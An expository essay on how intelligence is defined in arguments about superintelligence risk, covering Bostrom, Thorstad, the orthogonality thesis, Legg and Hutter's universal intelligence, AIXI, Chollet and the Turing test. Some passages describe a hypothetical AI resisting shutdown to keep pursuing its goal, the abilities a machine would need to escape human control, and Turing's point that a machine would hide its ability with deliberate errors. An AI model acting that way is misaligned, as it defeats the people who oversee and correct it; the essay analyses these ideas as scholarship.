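The computer scientist Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a one-dimensional and potentially infinite quantity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom modelled its growth with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Both definitions treat intelligence as a quantity. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought the prediction of a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depended on it. Processing speed and memory size are quantities, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence, and they don't seem to explain much of the difference between one person and another.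 A machine that runs at a tenth of another's speed can still do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It prefers Chalmers's version to Bostrom's and notes that Bostrom offered to replace the single number with a profile of many abilities. On speed, it answers that the time saved is itself the worry. A researcher who thinks a million times as fast as a person could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

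MIRI also defends using vague quantities. It imagines a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster because good ideas lead to more good ideas. The merchant has no unit of knowledge, but the prediction is informative and turns out to be right. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks talk of growing intelligence is meaningless. It is less effective against Davis, who was mainly objecting to claims about speed, because the merchant could not have worked out whether the rise would take a century or five thousand years.

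In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumptions about how fast intelligence would grow. At 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. An explosion therefore usually requires hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom said that such a curve would break down near physical limits, if not sooner. Thorstad expects it to break down much sooner, as other hyperbolic curves have, including a famous 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite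 in 2026.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit overall progress, since speeding up nine-tenths of a process can never make the whole more than ten times as fast. These objections don't depend on what intelligence is and still apply if "intelligence" is replaced with "programming ability", so they are harder for Chalmers to avoid than Davis's objections.

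Thorstad's last reason does depend on the scale. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. But the Elo ratings used in chess are logarithmic. Each 400-point lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The same progress is slow when measured by ratings and explosive when measured by odds, and the concept of intelligence gives no reason to prefer either measure.

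The risk depends on whether better AI keeps speeding up AI research. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. They agree that growth in finite systems eventually levels off, but say nobody knows where that will happen when AI does the research. Thorstad's reasons make an endless explosion very unlikely, but they don't show that growth will stop near the human level. The risk argument requires only that growth continue some way past that level.

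Thorstad also finds an error in the case for proportionality. Chalmers wrote that the difference in design capacities between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to invent a computer when the average person would invent nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The example therefore concerns design ability rather than intelligence, and it comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

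### The orthogonality thesis

The second premise of the risk argument comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he named it the orthogonality thesis. It states that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, one that it pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible.

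Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to given ends, which philosophers call instrumental rationality. In this sense of "intelligence", the thesis is close to obvious, because a method for finding good plans can serve any goal, just as a route planner works equally well for hospitals and casinos.

The orthogonality thesis becomes alarming when combined with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to pursue certain intermediate ones, such as survival, self-improvement and more resources. A paperclip maximiser doesn't have to hate anyone to become dangerous. It has reason to resist being switched off, because it can make more paperclips if it keeps running.

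Bostrom's wording leaves the strength of the thesis open. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, in which each pairing is possible in some environment. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom's arguments show that a hostile superintelligence is possible in theory, but people who cite them often treat hostility as likely. This objection is fair, because the way developers train AI surely affects which goals it ends up with.

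*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals altogether. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Even if this is true of all evolved minds, it only shows that intelligence develops to serve some values, which may not benefit others. A parasitic wasp, for example, learns what it needs to know to reproduce at the caterpillar's expense.

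### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the risk argument, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, superintelligence is more of the general intelligence people have, exceeding ours in virtually every domain. In the second, intelligence is only instrumental. The argument therefore rests on an equivocation, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

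They try to repair the argument by using a single sense of intelligence throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can think about their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could decide it was a waste of a life. A mind that exceeds us in every domain should be able to do this too, so it is no longer clear that such a mind could have every possible goal.

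Now suppose that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person, has a lot of it but is not dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider more than the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. But Müller and Cannon regard this ability to consider a wider situation as a mark of general intelligence. They imagine a much improved Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but somehow can't think that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

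Their comparison of a foot soldier with a general shows a weakness in this argument. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But that is still a choice of means. The general would go beyond instrumental reasoning only by asking whether to fight the war at all. A machine can likewise take more and more of the world into account without asking whether its final goal is worth pursuing.

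The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, and that both premises need only this kind. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and probably sometimes would, but he doubts that it would often change the goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser that considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems would compare the two goals by the criterion it already has, the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

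A paperclip maximiser would give up its goal in exceptional cases. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser complies. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström answers the question about unavailable thoughts by separating the ability to consider a claim from the tendency to accept it. Anyone can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but more intelligent people are less likely to believe it. A Go program could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false, and the program would reject it because it reasons well. If the claim is about suffering, the program could accept it without changing its behavior,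 since it isn't trying to reduce suffering.

This reply fails if there are moral truths that move anyone who understands them. Häggström says this would require an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover and that compels whoever knows it to act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't rule it out. Even if it held, we might not be safe, because if the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might convert us into something that feels more of it.

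Chalmers had described the same disagreement as one between David Hume, who thought reason can serve any values, and Immanuel Kant, who thought some values are more rational than others. He leaned towards Hume, but added that it isn't obvious that all AI systems will keep their goals separate from their reasoning, or that people do.

Häggström successfully answers the charge of equivocation. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine that produced better moral philosophy than anyone else would meet his standard in ethics even if it ignored its own conclusions. MIRI makes the same point about people, who can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. A mind can therefore be superintelligent in the first premise's sense and have the kind of goal the second premise allows. Häggström also claims that *all* intelligence is instrumental, which is more than his reply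 requires.

The remaining doubt is whether minds have fixed final goals. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched goals, it was never really a paperclip maximiser, and he later admitted this is somewhat circular. People often don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, and a machine that acquires its goals through training might not have a clear final goal either.

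A machine that revises its goals is safe only if it reliably settles on goals that spare us. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of counting the goals a superintelligence could settle on. It could settle on nearly any goal if orthogonality is true, but on only one if the Tall Order is true. The actual number may lie in between. The risk argument holds even if some goals are impossible, as long as a superintelligence might really end up with a goal that is fatal to us.

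### Prediction and steering

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Steering means bringing about one outcome instead of others, and the outcome can be anything. Their definition is therefore another instrumental one, but it lists prediction separately, as the source of the knowledge that good plans depend on.

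The mathematics of prediction is well developed. The book's online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explains that developers train AI models to output probabilities and reward them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. A perfect prediction scores 0. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains, the model scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If it had given rain a probability of only 0.1, it would have scored about −2.30.

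This rule rewards honesty. Suppose that the true chance of rain is *p* and the model reports *q*. Its average score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model can't gain by exaggerating its confidence or hiding it. The rule applies equally to a person, a program or a weather service. It doesn't produce a universal scale of intelligence, though, because someone must choose which events to ask about, and a system that predicts the weather best may predict elections badly.

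*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, objects that the definition merges understanding with acting. If intelligence includes steering by definition, every sufficiently intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, and the book has assumed part of its conclusion. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey without driving the car.

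This is logically correct, since a definition can't show that a system which predicts well will also pursue goals. But developers have been deliberately adding the ability to pursue goals. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes the rapid deployment of AI agents that browse the web, call on other software and run code by themselves. The risk argument applies to systems like these, whether or not we count a system that only predicts as intelligent.

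### What loss of control requires

Even a machine that reasons better than everyone might not be able to overpower them. Davis noted that brains grew a great deal during evolution before humans appeared, without giving any animal much power over the world. He suggested that a superintelligence's advantage over us might be like an elephant's over a mouse, not like ours over a mouse. MIRI answers that "intelligence" in this debate means the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or on a particular environment. This makes the link between intelligence and power true by definition, so whether improvements in AI design will produce that kind of power is a separate question.

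Luuk tries to separate the ingredients. He distinguishes intelligence, which he defines as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right, from knowledge and from control, the set of actions that a system is able and permitted to take. He argues that predictions of a sudden takeover often slide from one to another. In his model, an agent picks the most productive hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

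β + (1 − β)*r*

When productive hypotheses are very rare, a perfect chooser (β = 1) finds them ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, which is the largest advantage it can have. In his simulations, the perfect chooser took 9.4 units of time to make every available discovery when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as in a laboratory.

The ceiling comes partly from how he built the model. In the model, no agent can do better than β = 1, and a test takes the same time whoever designs it. In practice, a cleverer scientist might devise a more informative experiment or run many at once. Still, intelligence alone doesn't give a machine a laboratory, a password or the results of an experiment nobody has done.

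To escape human control, a machine would therefore need knowledge, access and a fairly wide range of abilities, including strategy, hacking and persuasion. As Müller and Cannon say, the first premise requires breadth. It also requires a comparison with people, since they would try to stop the machine. But the premise doesn't require a mind organised like ours. The machine's abilities could be unrelated to one another, as long as it had the ones that matter in a conflict.

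Good's inference requires even less, since ability at AI design is enough if returns don't diminish too much, and the orthogonality thesis requires only skill at choosing means. People rely on a human-like notion of intelligence when they assume that a machine brilliant at programming will be brilliant at persuasion too, because human abilities tend to go together. That assumption makes the danger look greater, and only measurements on machines can test it. The same notion can make the danger look smaller when people expect a machine that understands ethics to behave ethically. Better tests of ability wouldn't show whether it would, because a machine could answer every question about ethics correctly and still act on other goals.

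## Mathematical definitions meant for any agent

Most arguments about catastrophic risk treat intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Nothing in this notion is specific to people, so a measure based on it could apply equally to a person, a chess program and a superintelligence. Legg and Hutter proposed the best-known measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). IQ only ranks people against one another, so they wanted an absolute measure that would cover everything from trivial learning programs to superintelligent agents.

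Legg and Hutter meant their new measure to capture the familiar concept of intelligence. They compared experts' definitions of human intelligence and took the common core to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then tried to make each part of this phrase mathematically exact.

### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the sight of the coins is the observation and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head wins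 half the time, twice as often as one who always guesses none or two. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

Researchers can use rewards to test agents that can't follow instructions, as they do with animals. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what it is rewarded for, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

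The value *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Defining this total requires deciding how much early success counts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a time scale, so they let it depend on the environment. They include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and an environment that gives most of its reward early favours fast learners.

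The remaining quantity, *K*(μ), is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce them. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so the definition requires a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

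An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment μ. For each environment, one takes the agent's expected reward and multiplies it by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has half of that.

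Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. If an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, and it continues with 58. People who answer 10 prefer the simpler rule, and Legg and Hutter's weighting rewards agents that do the same.

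*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit. An agent can sensibly prefer simple explanations, but that doesn't mean a test of intelligence must give simple tasks most of the weight. The unequal weights do, however, protect the measure from the "no free lunch" theorem, which assumes that all problems count equally.

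Legg and Hutter checked that the measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any pattern. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, since chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. It does better if it remembers more of the past, and better still if it plans ahead. For example, an agent at a playground slide might get a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down on the next turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will never climb.

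Legg and Hutter were unsure where humans would rank on their measure of universal intelligence. Humans would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They thought that human universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms.

### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described some years earlier, has the highest possible Υ. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives each a probability based on its simplicity, using the same weights as the formula for Υ. After every observation, it rules out the environments that don't fit and adjusts the probabilities of the rest. It then works through all possible future sequences of actions and responses and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No agent has a higher average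 reward under these weights, but another agent can do better in a particular environment. For example, an agent built for chess could beat AIXI at chess while AIXI was still learning the rules.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces a given result would require running all the shorter candidates, but some never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. Υ also depends on *K*, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either. Even if *K* were available, working through all possible futures would take far too much computation.

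Legg and Hutter thought that a definition of intelligence could be correct without being a practical test. They compared this to defining a random sequence as one without any significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many, and a sequence that passes may still contain a deeper one. If statisticians had instead defined randomness as passing a certain set of tests, somebody could have constructed a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Similarly, somebody could build a machine that does well on IQ tests without being intelligent.

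Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence in their paper on the path from AGI to superintelligence. They see intelligence as a continuum, on which any superintelligence that people can build lies somewhere between humans and AIXI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which limits what an engine can do but doesn't explain how to build one.

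### Dependence on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, E and F. Agent A earns 1 in E and 0.2 in F, and agent B earns 0.2 in E and 1 in F. On one reference machine, the shortest program for E is 2 bits long and the shortest for F is 5 bits. On another machine, which can also run any program, the lengths are swapped.

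| | Weight of E | Weight of F | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.256 | 0.081 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.081 | 0.256 |

A's score is about three times B's on the first machine and about a third of B's on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, a program that translates them, so switching machines changes *K* by at most the length of the interpreter. Computer scientists often ignore this constant because it becomes negligible for long programs. In the formula for Υ, however, *K* is an exponent. A difference of 3 bits changes a weight eightfold, as in the example, and one of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

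Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter himself examined how bad the effect could be, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They used a slightly larger class of environments and discounted later rewards. A universal prior is their term for a set of weights that gives every environment in the class some weight above zero. They proved three results about intelligence scores, which hold for any margin, however small:

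- For any version of the measure, there is an AIXI with a different universal prior that scores within the margin of the lowest possible score.
- For any AIXI, there is a version of the measure on which it scores no more than the margin, while the best agent scores almost 1.
- For any policy that a computer can follow, there is a version of the measure on which it scores within the margin of the best possible score. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

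The second result has the simplest proof. AIXI must begin with some action. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment that gives no reward to an agent that begins with that action, and full reward forever to an agent that begins with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

The other two results depend on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI starts out 99 per cent certain that departing from a policy such as doing nothing will end all reward forever. It will follow the policy for as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from it, because it expects less than 0.01 from anything else. Because it doesn't try anything else, it can't discover its mistake. In a task that rewards correct predictions of the next bit, such an AIXI could keep using a method that is right a third of the time,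 although random guesses would be right half the time.

Pure prediction doesn't have this problem, because the evidence eventually corrects a bad starting assumption. A weather forecaster sees the next day's weather whatever they predicted, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding suitable exploration to AIXI can reduce the problem. But exploration can lose reward or be dangerous, and it improves only the agent, so the measure still needs a reference machine.

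Computable versions of AIXI can also fail. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a prior that prevents AIXI*tl*, a version with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter proved that some reference machines give absurd results, not that all of them do. They called the machines in their proofs unnatural and hoped that the results would help people find a natural one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, and proved that this method fails. Another idea is to require short interpreters, but this would allow Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine for a margin of 0.01, which needs only 7 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. One could also require a short interpreter in the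 other direction, but then whether a machine counts as natural depends on which machine is chosen as the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues respond to the score's dependence on the reference machine partly by using the score as a way to think about what happens when the range of tasks grows, rather than literally. If "all computable tasks" seems too broad, they suggest limiting the range to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. A softer alternative is to choose a reference machine that makes relevant environments simple, or to train a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which would serve the same purpose.

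This is a reasonable way to make the theory useful, but it gives up much of what made the measure universal. Legg and Hutter based their weights on computation to avoid favouring any culture or species. If people choose the machine to suit their interests, the weights depend on human interests again, as they do in Bostrom's "domains of interest". Universal intelligence is therefore still open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any single score is an artificial composite. It does show that the concept of intelligence can apply to any agent without mentioning people, but the mathematics hasn't provided a single correct set of weights.

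### A test that a computer can run

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes Υ as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already designed a family of tests that a computer could administer, intended for any system, biological or artificial, at any level of intelligence and any speed. They called their main proposal an "anytime" test because an examiner could stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

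Hernández-Orallo had already connected Kolmogorov complexity with human tests. His C-test asks people to continue series of letters, and a computer generates each series and calculates its complexity. The series "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with "m". The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" alternates between two simpler series, so it continues with "g", and it has a complexity of 12. People's scores correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. But the C-test only measures how well people find patterns, and they don't have to explore or plan.

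A test based on Υ would include exploration and planning, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found several faults in the formula. The most serious for superintelligence is that the weights fall so quickly as environments become more complex. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95 per cent of the total weight. An ordinary adult and a superintelligence that both mastered these environments could differ only in the remaining 5 per cent. By the same reasoning, an agent that solved every environment of up to 20 bits and failed at all the others would get more than 99.999 per cent of the available score, easily beating an agent that earned 90 per cent of the possible reward in every environment. Unlike IQ, Υ can in theory distinguish between minds above the best person, but most of the difference would be too small to measure.

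Using only complex environments wouldn't solve this, because a complex environment isn't always a difficult one. A long program might produce a detailed world in which every action earns the maximum reward. Or the difficult part might be reachable only through one sequence of actions that almost no agent would try.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore replaced *K* with a computable quantity, the length of a program plus the logarithm of the longest time it takes to respond. With logarithms to base 2, doubling that time adds as much complexity as lengthening the program by one bit. They also limited the number of environments and the number of turns in each, and excluded environments in which the agent's actions stop affecting its reward.

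Rewards in their test range from −1 to 1, and a random agent's expected reward must be exactly 0 in every environment. This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which IQ lacks. The anytime version also adjusts the complexity of the environments to suit the examinee, which avoids spending time on ones that are much too easy or too hard. The test still depends on the choice of reference machine, though they expected this choice to matter less as the number of environments and turns grows.

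### People against a simple algorithm

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version on 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The AI agent they tested was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and updates its estimates after every step.

The people and the algorithm took the same test, which had seven environments with three to nine cells each. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. The examinee could see the whole space but had to find out which character was which and where to go. The test had 350 steps in total, from 20 in the smallest environment to 80 in the largest, so that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. People saw coloured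 squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull for Evil would have given them information that the algorithm didn't have.

Random moves would average a score of 0. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, and the correlation between complexity and score was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

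Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to put people and machines on the same scale. Some of the reasons were practical, since the test was short and they had tuned the algorithm's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind. They also suspected a deeper problem in the weighting. Favoring simple environments produces simple patterns and leaves little room for social skills or for building on what one has already learned, and people are good at both.

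The result is weak evidence about universal intelligence, because seven small environments are a poor substitute for all computable ones. A non-significant difference in a sample of 20 people also doesn't show that people and Q-learning perform equally well. Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If their formula defined intelligence, researchers would have to accept such a result. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues instead rejected the test because it disagreed with what they already believed about people and Q-learning. A measure for all agents still has to agree with our judgements about familiar agents before anyone will trust it for unfamiliar ones such as a superintelligence, about which nobody has such judgements.

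The same group still saw a need for a universal test. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues complained that every psychological test in use lacked a mathematical foundation or couldn't be applied to every kind of system, and that most had both faults.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill at given tasks, because developers can use training data or built-in knowledge to make a system as good as they like at a task without making it any better at dealing with new tasks. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence.

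Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. This efficiency depends on the range of tasks, how much each task differs from what the system has met before, the system's priors (its built-in knowledge) and its experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly expresses the definition in words as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to do so. If two systems reach the same skill from the same starting point, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

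Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, but it doesn't account for practice before the test. Suppose an environment gives a thousandth of a point for each correct answer in its first 1,000 rounds. A person who gets the first 100 answers wrong, then works out the rule and makes no more mistakes, scores 0.9. A machine that needs 100,000 rounds to learn the same rule scores nothing if it starts untrained, but if its developers let it practise enough beforehand, it scores 1, more than the person.

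A machine trained to do well in nearly every environment would be superhuman by Legg and Hutter's measure. Chollet's measure also takes into account the experience used in that training. A person with the same priors who reached the same skill with about a thousandth of the experience would be about a thousand times as efficient, and therefore far more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the agent. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with the method developers use to train a language model, not with the finished model. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. If the machine that needs so much data were judged as a learning method starting with none, it would score badly on Υ too, and the two definitions would largely agree about it.

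They would still disagree about computing power. Legg and Hutter exclude it from the definition because we don't usually judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters to engineers but isn't part of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, takes a position in between. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

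Chollet's definition is also closer to people, because he wants to measure a human-like form of general intelligence. He built his test, the ARC puzzles, on knowledge as close as possible to what people have from birth. This makes comparisons with people fairer, because otherwise a person might get credit for learning what evolution had already supplied. But the definition requires an estimate of how much knowledge each examinee started with, which is difficult for a person and may be no easier for a machine trained on much of the internet.

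For superintelligence, the choice between the definitions matters most where data is scarce. A machine that needs 100,000 examples to learn a task might read X-rays better than any doctor, because hospitals have millions of X-rays, but be useless in the first week of an epidemic caused by an unknown virus. Bostrom's definition is about performance, so how the machine learned to read X-rays doesn't count against it. But "virtually all domains of interest" presumably includes new epidemics, and to outperform people there, the machine would have to learn from a few cases or have prepared for almost anything.

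## Thought experiments about performance without understanding

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mentions only performance, so a machine could meet it without understanding anything it did. Many philosophers think that even perfect performance wouldn't make a machine intelligent, and they support this by imagining machines that give the right answers in the wrong way, but they draw different conclusions about what these machines lack. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that such a machine has no intelligence (meaning thought or reason). Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that it has no understanding, and he later put more weight on its lack of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that somebody could accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a program might understand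 Chinese without being conscious, or a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

### Turing's proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

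The game covers almost any subject that people can discuss in writing, but a machine can't do better in it than imitate a person perfectly. In one of Turing's sample answers, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, he explains that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being given away by its accuracy. A superintelligence would have to hide most of what makes it superior. Turing knew that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from people, and he claimed only that passing would be good enough.

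The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can know that anyone else thinks, and that people politely assume that others do. He also compared his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner asks follow-up questions to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". A machine that played a recording of a sonnet would fail at the first follow-up question, but Block's machine, which is in effect also a recording, would pass.

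### Block's machine

Block began by removing the human judge, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that everybody laughed at them, it might ask who in particular they were thinking of. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore considered a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this standard and has, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster".

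People can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. In Block's thought experiment, a very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say, and a machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is over.

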